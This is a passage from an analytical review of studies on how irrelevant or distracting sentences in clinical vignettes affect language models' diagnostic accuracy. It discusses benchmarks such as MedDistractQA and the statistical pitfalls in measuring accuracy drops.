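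ReAcc tends to fall as researchers add versions, so scores based on different numbers of versions are not comparable. Random variation also lowers it. A model that answers a question correctly 98% of the time has only an 87% chance of being right seven times in a row, even if the differences between versions don't affect its accuracy. Cocchieri and colleagues ran each version once and describe their measures as deliberately strict. ReCon gives full credit to a model that chooses the same wrong answer every time.

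### Comparing easy and hard questions

Suppose that distractors lower a model's accuracy from 95% to 90% on easy questions and from 50% to 45% on hard ones. Whether difficulty makes distractors more harmful depends on the scale:

| Measure | 95% to 90% | 50% to 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | 5 points | 5 points |
| Relative drop | 5% | 10% |
| Increase in errors | 100% | 10% |
| Fall in the odds of a correct answer | 53% | 18% |

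The odds of a correct answer are the number of right answers for each wrong one. They fall from 19 to 9 on the easy questions and from 1 to about 0.82 on the hard questions. Accuracy drops by the same number of percentage points on both sets, which is a larger share of the original accuracy on the hard questions. The proportional change in errors or odds is much greater on the easy questions.

All four calculations are correct, but they serve different purposes. The drop in percentage points shows how many more patients would receive a wrong diagnosis, which is five per hundred cases for both models. Someone replacing a system that doctors trust because it is rarely wrong might care more that its errors have doubled. Manczak and colleagues reported relative drops for the different exam steps, so their figures are not comparable with drops in percentage points. A claim that distractors do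 more harm on hard questions is much safer if it holds on several scales, and readers can check this when both accuracies are published.

### Variation between identical runs

A language model can give different answers to the same question. It usually chooses among likely words partly at random, and small differences can remain even when researchers set the "temperature", which controls that randomness, to zero. Some answers would therefore change even if researchers added no irrelevant evidence.

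*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tests models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which vaccines the government funds. It poses each question with and without the text of the relevant rule. Across 28 models, 26 of 3,398 pairs of answers (0.8%) were right without the rule and wrong with it. Epstein labels these cases "distracted", although the added text was the correct rule and therefore highly relevant.

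In an earlier version of the test, Epstein ran one model twice under identical conditions at temperature zero. The two runs differed on 8 of 284 results, or 2.8%. If half of those differences went from right to wrong, chance alone would produce a rate of 1.4%, which is higher than 0.8%. Eight differences from one model are too few for a precise estimate but enough to show that the 0.8% cannot be read as a real effect, as Epstein also concludes.

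Random variation affects the number of flips more than the net drop in accuracy. If two clean runs of the 1,000-question test differ on 40 questions, 20 in each direction, then roughly 20 of the 60 negative flips and 20 of the 30 positive ones would be ordinary variation. The net drop would still be 30 questions, but a claim that distractors changed 9% of the results would be nearly double the real figure of about 5%. A second clean run is an easy way to measure this variation, but many studies don't include one.

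Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from the choice of questions, since another set might have been easier. Prediction variance comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and researchers can reduce it by running each question several times and averaging the scores. Wang found that when two models are compared on the same questions, prediction variance is usually larger than data variance, so averaging helps a great deal. On a programming test with 164 questions, a difference typically has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores that both models answered the same questions. Comparing their scores question by question lowers the threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated runs as well lowers it to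 between 2 and 4. The same reasoning applies when one model answers two versions of each question.

Comparing many models creates another risk of false findings. Epstein's 28 models form 378 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, about 19 pairs would appear to differ at the usual 5% threshold. Epstein therefore applied a correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Studies that test many models with several kinds of distractor need a similar correction.

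### Clean accuracy and the size of the drop

Plotting each model's accuracy drop against its clean accuracy is a misleading way to test whether better models are more robust, because the drop is itself clean accuracy minus accuracy with the added evidence. If a model scores too high in the clean run by chance, its drop is too large by the same amount, which makes models with high clean accuracy look less robust than they are.

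This problem also occurs in clinical trials. In many trials of blood pressure drugs, pressure fell most in the patients who started with the highest readings, and researchers concluded that the drugs worked better in those patients. According to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, the pattern disappeared under a more suitable analysis.

The size of the effect follows from a formula in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, a paper on recovery. Let C be clean accuracy and N accuracy with distractors, with standard deviations s_C and s_N across models, and let r be the correlation between C and N. With the sign reversed, because a drop is a negative change, the formula is:

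correlation of C with the drop = (s_C − r × s_N) / √(s_C² + s_N² − 2 × r × s_C × s_N)

If C and N were unrelated random numbers with the same spread, r would be 0 but the correlation would still be 1/√2, or about 0.71, so a researcher could find a strong correlation in meaningless data.

The choice of scale can produce the opposite error and make accurate models look robust. If a distractor lowers every model's odds of a correct answer by 30%, a model at 95% accuracy falls to 93% and a model at 60% falls to 51%. The stronger model loses 2 points and the weaker one 9, although the odds fall by the same proportion. This is one reason to be cautious about the correlation between clean accuracy and robustness in MedDistractQA (r² of 0.58 and 0.49 for its two kinds of distractor), which Vishwanath and colleagues say does not establish causality.

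Researchers can remove the first problem by measuring clean accuracy on one half of the questions and the drop on the other half, so that luck in one half does not affect the other. The second problem has no similar fix, but measuring the drop in both percentage points and odds would show how much the conclusion depends on the scale.

### The controls a sound test needs

Adding an irrelevant sentence also makes the case longer and puts more text between the patient's findings and the question, and either change could lower accuracy. A sound test therefore compares the distractor with relevant or neutral text of the same length. One neutral choice would be to repeat a sentence already in the vignette, since a repeated finding has a likelihood ratio of 1. If accuracy falls just as much with the repeated sentence, the distractor's content did not cause the drop.

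Hong and colleagues made this comparison with four models. Average accuracy was about 65% without an added sentence, 40.8% when the sentence pointed to a wrong option, and 78.5% when it pointed to the right one. Extra length cannot explain both changes, so the models must have been responding to the option the sentence pointed to. Tests with random distractors can therefore understate the harm, because some distractors will happen to point to the right answer and offset part of the loss caused by others.

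Studies also need to vary where the distractor appears. Hong and colleagues placed their distractors at the end of the vignette, just before the question, then repeated the test with the same sentences in the middle and at the beginning. All nine models did worst with the distractor at the end, by 4.1 to 10.5 points. A study that uses only the end position therefore measures something close to the worst case, while an irrelevant remark in a real record could be anywhere.

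Researchers should also sample several distractors for each question, since a single one may be unusually harmful or harmless, and report the average and worst drops in accuracy separately. In MEDQA-TD, GPT-OSS-120B wrote up to eight candidate sentences for each wrong option, and Hong and colleagues kept the most damaging one. For the two models they examined, this lowered accuracy by roughly 7 to 12 points more than picking a candidate at random. The selected sentences are useful for a stress test, but they overstate the harm from a typical sentence of the same kind.

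Finally, clinicians need to check that the added sentences haven't changed the correct answers. Two PhD students in geriatric epidemiology reviewed 100 of the 2,546 questions in MEDQA-TD, and neither thought any added sentence changed the answer. With a sample of that size, the answer could still have changed in up to about 3% of all the questions. That would explain little of a 20-point drop in accuracy, but it could explain all of a 3-point drop in a strong model. The reviewers also judged whether a clinician would use the added sentence as evidence, which is a more direct test of irrelevance. One answered "possibly" for one question and the other for four.

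## The view that models cannot set irrelevant evidence aside

A competent doctor will diagnose gout in a man with a swollen knee whether or not his notes mention his aunt's parrot. If a language model also ignores such details, adding them should not change its accuracy, apart from random variation that raises it about as often as it lowers it. In most experiments, however, accuracy falls, and some researchers conclude from this that models do not separate relevant from irrelevant evidence.

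Even a small drop in accuracy supports the argument, because an irrelevant sentence shouldn't lower accuracy at all. The argument also doesn't depend on a theory of how models work. Vishwanath and colleagues state the conclusion most strongly, writing that language models "natively lack the logical mechanisms" for telling relevant clinical information from irrelevant. Restrepo and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their chest X-ray cases. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, says in MIT's *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* that models are "fragile to changes that human clinicians are not".

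### Sentences written around a wrong option

The main evidence for this view is MedDistractQA, which Vishwanath and colleagues released in April 2025. For each MedQA question, they took a medical term from a randomly chosen wrong option. They had GPT-4o write a short, natural-sounding sentence that used the term but had no clinical value, then added this distractor to the vignette.

In the Nonliteral version, the added sentence uses the medical term in a non-medical sense. One question asks what kind of virus is causing a six-year-old boy's painful urination and cloudy, red urine. The right answer is a virus with double-stranded DNA. The added sentence is the patient's joke about single-stranded DNA, which appears in one of the wrong options.

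In the Bystander version, the added sentence describes a real medical problem in someone other than the patient, such as a relative, a friend or a pet. One example uses the same case of benzodiazepine intoxication as MuddyMaze. GPT-4o added that the man's aunt has a friend who carries candy because of low blood sugar. When GPT-4o later answered the question, it chose hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar).

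Vishwanath and colleagues tested 29 models, some open (anyone can download them) and others proprietary (companies offer them only through their own services). The table shows the average accuracy drop for each group, in percentage points.

| Group | Models | Nonliteral | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, general | 18 | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| Open, medical | 3 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Proprietary | 8 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

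Every model lost accuracy on both versions, by 2.2 to 17.8 points on Nonliteral and 1.3 to 17.9 points on Bystander. Proprietary reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the most robust. Averaged over all the models, accuracy fell by 10.1 points on diagnosis questions, one of the largest drops, and rose slightly on legal and ethical questions.

Additional training on medical text made no significant difference overall, although a comparison with only three medical models could easily miss a real effect. Telling models to ignore irrelevant information didn't help significantly either. Models that were more accurate on questions without irrelevant information tended to lose less accuracy when it was added, which Vishwanath and colleagues attribute to a better understanding of medicine.

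Vishwanath and colleagues also tried adding textbook passages, a common way of improving a model's answers. A program compared each question with the paragraphs of *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine* and put the most similar paragraph into the prompt. Most models did worse, with changes ranging from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 1.9. They interpret this as another case of distraction. But a paragraph chosen for its similarity to the question may well be relevant, and a model could go wrong by misapplying it. The result therefore doesn't establish that irrelevance is what makes the extra text harmful.

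The same group then repeated the experiment in neurosurgery. In *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models on the self-assessment*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) gave 28 models 2,904 text-only questions from a bank that trainees use to prepare for their board exams. They added only Nonliteral sentences to the questions. Accuracy fell by between 5.6 and 20.4 points for general open models and by between 1.4 and 6.7 for proprietary models. Six models passed on the original questions, and one of them failed once the sentences were added.

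The neurosurgery study helps to rule out memorisation as an explanation for the MedDistractQA results. MedQA is public, so models may have seen its questions and answers during training, and an extra sentence could lower accuracy by making a memorised question harder to recognise. The neurosurgery questions are proprietary, so memorisation is less likely to explain the drop there.

However, the main limitation of both studies is that their distractors name something in a wrong option, so their effect may be quite different from that of random distractors. A remark that the aunt's friend carries an umbrella would be just as irrelevant as the one about candy, but it might lower accuracy much less. In both printed examples from MedDistractQA, the distractor also comes directly before the question, where Hong and colleagues found that targeted distractors lower accuracy the most.

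### The exam-hint objection

GPT-4o treated the joke in the boy's case as a hint from the examiner. It chose parvovirus, which has single-stranded DNA, while noting that parvovirus does not usually cause urinary infections. It evidently had the medical knowledge to doubt its answer, but gave more weight to the supposed hint.

This would often be a good strategy in an exam. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME, 2021) warns its question writers about "clang clues", words in the vignette that reappear in the correct option. In its example, a man experiences the world as "unreal" and the right answer is "derealization". The match can also be in meaning, as when a vignette mentions bone pain and the answer begins with "osteo-", or with low blood sugar and hypoglycaemia.

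NBME also explained in an older guide that its writers include incidental findings but avoid "red herrings", meaning information intended to lead candidates away from the right answer. MedQA includes mock exams whose writers may not follow these rules, and the question about *Chlamydia* seems to break them. Still, it is reasonable for a model trained on exam questions to treat a striking phrase shared with an option as a sign of the right answer, although in MedDistractQA such a phrase always points to a wrong one.

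Part of the drop may therefore be an artefact of the exam format. Those who think models cannot filter evidence can reasonably reply that a model trained to look for hints may also look for them in a hospital note, where nobody has planted any. The exam format also explains the candy example less well, where GPT-4o wrote that the candy "supports this possibility", as though the friend's low blood sugar were a finding in the patient. Two printed replies are too few to show how common either kind of reasoning was, and a model's written reasoning does not always reveal what produced its answer.

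### Everyday sentences and no answer options

Removing the answer options tests the objection more directly, because an added sentence can then no longer match one of them. In *Understanding the Limitations of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, researchers at Amazon took 512 diagnostic cases from MedQA and asked nine models to name the diagnosis in their own words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote ten "red herrings" for each case, everyday sentences about the patient's hobbies, work or home, and the researchers scattered them through the vignette.

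They also made two other versions of each case, one with common medical abbreviations and one rewritten in a more conversational style. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell with each change, averaged over three runs. A minus sign means accuracy rose.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Red herrings | Abbreviations | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
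| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6 | 2.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 62.6 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| MedGemma-27B | 58.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.0 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40.5 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.9 | 9.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| MedGemma-4B | 35.0 | 6.5 | 1.4 | −1.3 |

The headline figure of 9.4 points is the loss for Llama 3.1 8B with red herrings. The average loss was 4.3 points with red herrings and about 2 points each with abbreviations and rewriting. gpt-oss-120b and MedGemma-27B lost less with red herrings than with either of the other changes, so their small losses may reflect a general sensitivity to altered text rather than special difficulty with irrelevant evidence.

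All nine models did worse with red herrings, but the losses were not statistically significant for gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma-27B. The significance test did not compare results case by case, which makes real drops harder to detect. It also counted three runs of each case as three separate cases, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. A real loss of a point or two in the strongest models is still possible.

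The researchers then tested two of the weaker models further. Replacing the red herrings with blank spaces left accuracy almost unchanged, so the content of the sentences seems to have caused the drop. Blank space is an imperfect control, though, because models often process a long run of spaces as only a few tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, one red herring lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points, five lowered it by 9.6 and ten by 9.4, so the loss had levelled off by the fifth sentence.

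In one printed case, a 61-year-old man's kidneys failed two weeks after doctors passed a catheter into his heart. The correct diagnosis is that the procedure dislodged cholesterol, which blocked small blood vessels. One of the red herrings was that he had recently renovated his kitchen with granite countertops. Llama 3.1 8B reasoned that granite contains silica and diagnosed a kidney crisis from scleroderma, an autoimmune disease, "due to silica exposure". Breathing in silica dust at work does raise the risk of scleroderma, but choosing granite countertops is very weak evidence of such exposure. Llama also answered most of the original cases wrongly, so it might have missed this one even without the red herrings.

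Given the same case, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the countertops in its reasoning, wrote "Not relevant", and reached the correct diagnosis. It also called the man's taste in documentaries "filler". This is a single example, but it's hard to reconcile with the claim that language models in general cannot set irrelevant evidence aside.

For the weaker models, this study is better evidence than MedDistractQA that irrelevant statements distort diagnosis. The irrelevant sentences contained no medical terms, and there were no wrong options for them to match. A specialist reviewed the red herrings in 51 of the cases and judged that none had medical significance. The exam-hint objection still partly applies, because the cases read like exam questions and a model might treat the mention of granite as a hint.

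### Risk scores in psychiatry

Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, tested for the same weakness in a task other than diagnosis by asking four models to score the risk that a psychiatric patient would need to go to hospital. They invented 50 patients, each described by 15 features such as current diagnosis, sleep and depression score. They then added supposedly irrelevant features, including eye colour and favourite season, five at a time up to 50. With four wordings of the prompt and five repeats of every combination, they ran 44,000 simulations.

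The invented patients have no correct risk score, so Panda and colleagues measured how far the score moved:

instability = |average score with added features − average score without them|

The first five features produced the largest shift, and further features added less and less. Panda and colleagues conclude that ordinary medical records may already contain enough irrelevant detail to make models unreliable.

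Random variation alone could produce much of this pattern. Because the formula ignores the direction of the change, chance differences between runs count as instability instead of canceling out. If a model's score for the same patient varies from run to run with a standard deviation of σ, the means of two sets of five identical runs will differ by about 0.5σ on average. This difference would appear as soon as the first features were added, and would not grow as more were added.

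A continued rise in instability as more features are added is better evidence, because constant random variation would not cause it. Panda and colleagues tested for this rise in each of the 16 combinations of model and prompt. By their own corrected threshold for significance, they found it in eight: all four prompts for GPT-4o mini, three for Llama 3.3, one for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This result is much more mixed than their summary, which reports significant shifts in nearly all settings.

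Some of the added features are not clearly irrelevant. Exercise, relationship status and skipping breakfast could all reasonably affect a judgement about mental health. A model that changes its score slightly when told that a patient lives with a partner may be reasoning well.

The models' explanations are more troubling. In one response, having a driving licence added 0.5 to a patient's risk, with the explanation that it was a possible "barrier to accessing care". Other responses lowered the risk slightly for drinking coffee or picking up litter. The prompts asked for the contribution of individual features, which may have led the models to give a reason for each one. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that the stated contributions may not match what determined the score.

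### Whether clinicians ignore such sentences

The argument that models cannot filter out irrelevant evidence rests on the assumption that such evidence would not make a competent clinician less accurate. Vishwanath and colleagues describe the necessary filtering as "second nature to trained neurosurgeons", but no neurosurgeons took their altered test. The assumption is surely right for a sentence about a fish having a heart attack, one of their MedDistractQA examples, but it is less certain for more ordinary distractions.

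*Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede, 2024) compared ChatGPT with junior doctors who had taken part in earlier experiments. In two of these experiments, some vignettes described the patient as difficult, for example aggressive or distrustful, which rarely bears on the diagnosis. The doctors' accuracy fell by 10 points in both. In another experiment, the vignettes included a prominent finding that suggested a wrong diagnosis. Their accuracy fell from 54% to 39% when the finding came at the beginning and to 44% when it came at the end.

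Over these three experiments, the doctors lost 12 points on average, ChatGPT 4.0 lost 21 and the older ChatGPT 3.5 lost 9. The figures for ChatGPT come from a few dozen vignettes at most, and its results did not differ significantly from the doctors'. Many of the prominent findings were misleading rather than irrelevant. A patient with stomach cancer, for instance, had taken anti-inflammatory painkillers for years and had a father with a stomach ulcer, both of which make an ulcer more likely.

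The same kind of finding can also mislead medical students. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, gave 12 cases to 58 students and scored each diagnosis from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.27 without a distracting finding, 0.17 with one at the end and 0.11 with one at the beginning. The students were inexperienced and had been told to work as quickly as possible. Al Essa and colleagues also cite earlier research in which the effect did not appear among doctors who knew the relevant diseases well. That would support the assumption about competent clinicians, but it would also mean that resisting distraction depends partly on medical knowledge.

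*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which Ghassemi co-wrote, compares people and models more directly. The researchers changed the patient's gender or style of writing and asked four models and 36 medical students about treatment, including whether the patient needed tests or other resources. They report that the models were more sensitive than the students to these changes, but that the students were more sensitive when a language model had turned the case into a conversation or a summary.

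The first of these results is weaker than it looks. Gourabathina and colleagues measured stability by mutual information, which is high when the answer to one version of a case helps predict the answer to the other. The measure is always low when a model gives nearly everyone the same answer. A model that recommended tests for every patient would score zero, even though its answers never changed. The models in this study recommended extra resources for almost all patients and almost never advised managing the problem at home, so their low scores may reflect uniform answers rather than unstable ones.

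### From a drop in accuracy to a missing ability

Even if good clinicians lose no accuracy, a drop in accuracy does not prove that models cannot filter evidence. In the knee case, the odds of gout over pseudogout were 4 to 1. If a model wrongly treats an irrelevant sentence as doubling the odds of pseudogout, the odds of gout fall to 2 to 1, and the model still gives the right answer. If the odds had started at 3 to 2, the same mistake would have lowered them to 3 to 4, and the model would have answered pseudogout.

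A model that never sets irrelevant evidence aside could therefore keep most of its accuracy on clear-cut cases, while a model that only occasionally fails to do so could lose several percentage points on close ones. The size of the drop depends on how often the model misjudges a sentence, how badly it does so, and how strongly it favoured the right answer before the irrelevant evidence was added. A model that knows more medicine will usually favour the right answer more strongly from the start, which would explain why stronger models lose less accuracy even if they are no better at recognising irrelevant evidence.

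Exam results for medical students show a similar pattern. In the older guide, NBME describes a question about kidney disease that came in three forms. Among students in the bottom fifth of the exam, 90% answered the direct question correctly, 82% the version with a short vignette and 66% the version with a longer one. Among the top fifth, 98% or 99% answered each form correctly. The longer vignette also left more of the findings for the students to interpret, so it did not test distraction alone. Knowing less about kidney disease is a simpler explanation for the weaker students' results than being unable to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

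Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that stronger models "can recognize illogical information", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that language models natively lack the means to do so. Their results for two medical models, Meerkat and UltraMedical, also count against the word "natively". Both models were made by giving the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model further medical training. Meerkat lost significantly less accuracy than the original Llama on both kinds of sentence, while UltraMedical showed no significant change. How easily a model is distracted therefore seems to depend at least partly on its training.

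## The view that capable models mostly ignore irrelevant evidence

If training affects how well a model resists distraction, better models should lose less accuracy, and they generally do. In MedDistractQA, proprietary models lost less than 4 points on average, while general open models lost almost 11. In the Amazon study of everyday red herrings, the two most accurate models lost the least. The second reading of the experiments, based on this pattern, is that failing to ignore irrelevant evidence is mostly a problem with small and old models. If so, the accuracy loss should shrink as models improve, and it should be small when the added text is plain noise rather than a sentence written around a wrong option.

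If this view is right, strong models may slip occasionally but should lose little accuracy to random distractors, even when there are many. Two experiments come close to testing this prediction, one with everyday chatter and one with old medical reports.

### Small talk between the sentences of a case

Safrai, Azaria and colleagues (2024), in *Does small talk with a medical provider affect ChatGPT's medical counsel?*, asked whether a chatbot could work from the transcript of a doctor's appointment, which would also contain small talk. They paid 35 people online to write five sentences each about their last few days, as if to a friend. After dropping the shortest, they had 143 sentences, including one about biking to the park and watching the birds. A program inserted one of these after every sentence of 122 questions from USMLE Step 3, so about half the sentences were irrelevant. GPT-3.5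 and GPT-4 answered each question once with the answer options and once without, and a doctor marked the answers.

| Model | Form of question | Correct without small talk (%) | Correct with small talk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 72.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | Open | 61.5 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4 | Multiple choice | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| GPT-4 | Open | 67.2 | 67.2 |

When small talk was added to the cases, GPT-3.5 got 21 fewer open questions right, a statistically significant drop. It got 4 fewer multiple-choice questions right, which could easily be chance. The answer options may have helped, since a model that has failed to use the case details correctly can still pick a plausible diagnosis from a short list. GPT-4's scores did not change.

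GPT-3.5's explanations for its wrong answers did not draw on the small talk, but GPT-4o based its answer in the MedDistractQA example directly on the joke about DNA. So small talk and targeted distractors seem to cause errors in different ways, and a model can withstand one but not the other.

The result for GPT-4 is less precise than it looks. If 12 of its 122 answers flipped, six in each direction, the 95% confidence interval for the drop would extend more than 5 points either way, and the study could have missed a real loss of a few points. Safrai and colleagues also warn that people talk differently to doctors. They asked ten more people for sentences they would say to a doctor, and these were closer in wording to the exam questions than the original small talk was, so GPT-4 might not ignore them as easily.

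### Old reports beside a chest X-ray

Restrepo and colleagues tested eight newer models on hospital material instead of exam questions. They used 1,000 chest X-rays, half normal and half showing exactly one of five conditions, such as fluid around the lungs. They gave the models each X-ray with its accompanying text and asked whether the X-ray was abnormal.

The researchers then placed up to five older reports, written by GPT-5, before the current material. These described a brain scan, an abdominal scan, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and an earlier chest X-ray, all dated 3 to 12 months before the current examination. Only the earlier chest X-ray had any bearing on the case. The old reports were all normal if the current X-ray was abnormal, and all abnormal if it was normal. They therefore always pointed towards the wrong answer, which makes this a harder test than one with randomly chosen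 reports.

The table shows the six models with published accuracies. Guessing scores 50% on a yes-or-no question, so the fourth column gives the share of its advantage over guessing that each model lost. The last column gives the range of each model's negative flip rate as the number of reports changed.

| Model | No old reports (%) | With old reports (%) | Advantage over guessing lost | Negative flip rate (%) |
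|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86 | 85 | 3% | 0.9–1.2 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 84 | 6% | 1.3–2.8 |
| MedGemma | 84 | 80 | 12% | not given |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 85 | 71 | 40% | 8.6–18.8 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 79 | 66 | 45% | 9.1–18.1 |
| Janus-Pro | 70 | 53 | 85% | 13.1–21.1 |

Janus-Pro's lowest score with any number of reports was 53%, barely better than a coin toss. Like LLaVA, it is an open general model. The two MedGemma models are also open, but they are small and have medical training. Without irrelevant evidence, MedGemma 1.5 scored within a point of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but it then lost 14 points, so a high initial score did not guarantee robustness.

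The flip rates measure how many individual answers changed, which the averages can hide. GPT-5 was right on about 860 X-rays without the old reports. At its highest flip rate, about 24 of those answers became wrong, while its total number of correct answers fell by about 20. For Gemini 3 Pro, both figures are about 10. The steady averages of these two models therefore hide very few changes. It is less clear how many answers changed for two other open models, Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2. Restrepo and colleagues describe their accuracy as fluctuating slightly, and their flip rates stayed below 10%, which could still mean dozens of changed answers.

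These rates are approximate. Janus-Pro's highest published rate, 21%, is too low to account for its fall from 70% to 53%, and the paper's figures for swapped reports have the same problem.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro also gave nearly the same answers when the researchers reworded the prompt. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored about 0.95 and 0.96 with the old reports included. LLaVA, Janus-Pro and Llama 3.2 scored below 0.3. GPT-5 may have had an advantage because it wrote the old reports, but they affected Gemini 3 Pro just as little.

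The prompt made the reports easier to ignore by labelling them as history, giving their dates, and keeping them apart from the current material. In a companion experiment, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83% from the current text alone, so much of the task was to find the current report and rely on it. When that report came from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, both models scored below 20%. This does not contradict the view, because a false report is misleading rather than irrelevant. But it suggests that the models' robustness depends partly on labels, which a stray remark in a doctor's note would not have.

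### Typing errors and missing words

*Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026, *JMIR AI*) tested noise that damages the words already in a text, using typing errors, words replaced by others that sound alike, and deleted words. The models judged the sentiment of tweets, sorted medical abstracts by type of disease, and answered questions about medical notes. They did not diagnose patients, and the study did not test irrelevant evidence because the texts gained no new statements.

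Performance improved or fell by less than 5% of its original value in 151 of 270 comparisons, and fell by more than half in 15. The comparisons are not independent, because they come from 72 combinations of model, task and type of text damage, each scored in three or four ways. Counting each combination once gives a similar result, with 40 of the 72 stable or improved. Deleting words did the most harm, as only 8 of the 24 combinations with deletions were stable or improved, compared with 15 for typing errors and 17 for sound-alike words.

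Some of the improvements may not be real. One abstract described gallbladder cancer. A model labelled it a tumour, but the answer key listed it as a digestive disease. When typing errors or other damage altered words such as "cancer", the model switched to the digestive label and was marked correct. Both labels are reasonable, so the model's score rose because it had lost useful information. The results support the general idea that models can cope with messy text, but a model that can read "diabtes" as "diabetes" may still be misled by a correctly spelled sentence about someone else's diabetes.

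### What is known about models released in 2026

The prediction matters most for current models, but there is little direct evidence about them. The newest MedDistractQA results are from October 2026, when Hong and colleagues tested nine open models released in 2024 or 2025. The models lost 7 to 13 points, averaged over the two kinds of distractor. A brief search in December 2026 found no MedDistractQA results for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash or any other model released that year.

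Capability explains only part of the variation in accuracy loss among those nine open models. Llama 3.1 8B lost the least, 7.2 points, although its accuracy without irrelevant evidence was only 61.7%. MedGemma-27B started at 73.3% and lost 8.1 points. Qwen3-8B offers a closer comparison because it can answer with or without written reasoning. Without reasoning, its accuracy fell from 63.4% to 50.3%, and with reasoning, from 77.5% to 70.0%. Reasoning cut the loss from 13.1 points to 7.5, but the improvement is smaller when measured in odds. The odds of a correct answer fell by 32% with reasoning and 42% without it.

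In *KlinikeBench* (2026), a wider test of clinical skills, Claude Opus 5.5 made the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 87.4%. The benchmark also scores whether a model asks the necessary questions and uses the required tools. These results show that current models diagnose well, but they don't measure how much accuracy the models would lose to irrelevant evidence.

*CLIMB* (2026) comes a little closer to testing this view, because it compares cases with one disease to cases in which the patient also has a second. Given the full record, GPT-5.6 named a given disease in 85.7% of cases when the patient had no other, and in 77.4% when a second was present. The drop was less than half as large for a fixed reader used for comparison. The additional findings were real evidence of another disease, so a model had good reason to consider them. Still, GPT-5.6 missed a correct diagnosis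 more often when they were present, which is a reason not to assume that strong models handle any extra information well.

In tests by Luo and colleagues, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 81.2%, a difference of one case, when simulated patients were vague, and to 63.5% when they invented symptoms. All five models did significantly worse with patients who invented symptoms, but none did with vague or incoherent patients. In *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), misleading context lowered average accuracy across 11 model configurations from 71.1% to 38.0%. The large losses from invented symptoms and misleading context are compatible with the view that capable models ignore irrelevant evidence, since false statements about a case are not irrelevant, but they make that view less reassuring.

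### Whether improvement is a general rule

Outside medicine, a strong model has lost more accuracy than this view implies. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score over a varied set of tests fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with the mildest kind of distractor and to 48.0 with the hardest. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, its score fell from 84.4 to 72.0 with the mildest kind. The later Gemini 3 Pro lost only a point on the chest X-rays, but the tasks are so different that the smaller loss may not be due to the model.

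Results for open models also cast doubt on the idea that larger models are more robust. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell 1,000 MedQA cases in three ways. One version kept a clinician's voice. In the other two, patients told the story, either through worries about money and work or through family, tradition and metaphor. Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters averaged 63.5% on the clinical version and about 54% on the patients' versions. Larger models were more accurate, but the gap was no smaller for them.

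In one case, a patient with dementia says they do not see "phantoms or spirits". The clinical version states that the patient has no hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease. With the patient's wording, 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, in which visual hallucinations are typical. The models seem to have responded to the mention of phantoms and missed the denial.

The patients' stories were more than twice as long as the clinical version, and most added some medically relevant detail, so the extra text was not all irrelevant. In 84 retellings, the text happened to include the whole original vignette, so no evidence was missing, but accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinical version. These results make it hard to claim that robustness grows steadily with size. However, Singh and colleagues tested no model above 24 billion parameters, so it is unclear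 whether the much larger commercial models have the same weakness.

### Hidden flips and easy questions

A model's average accuracy can fall only slightly even when many of its answers change, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones. There was little of this in the X-ray experiment for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose correct answers became wrong about as rarely as their small losses suggest. The small-talk study gives only total scores, so many answers could still have changed. For example, GPT-4 answered 102 multiple-choice questions correctly with small talk and 102 without it, but they may not have been the same questions.

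Another objection is that the questions have become too easy. Vals AI's *MedQA*, a public leaderboard, no longer covers new models because their scores no longer distinguish them. In April 2026 its top three models all scored between 96.3% and 96.6%. A large drop from 96% would still be visible, but a model at that level probably favors the correct answer by a wide margin on most questions, so the added sentence could influence it without changing its answer.

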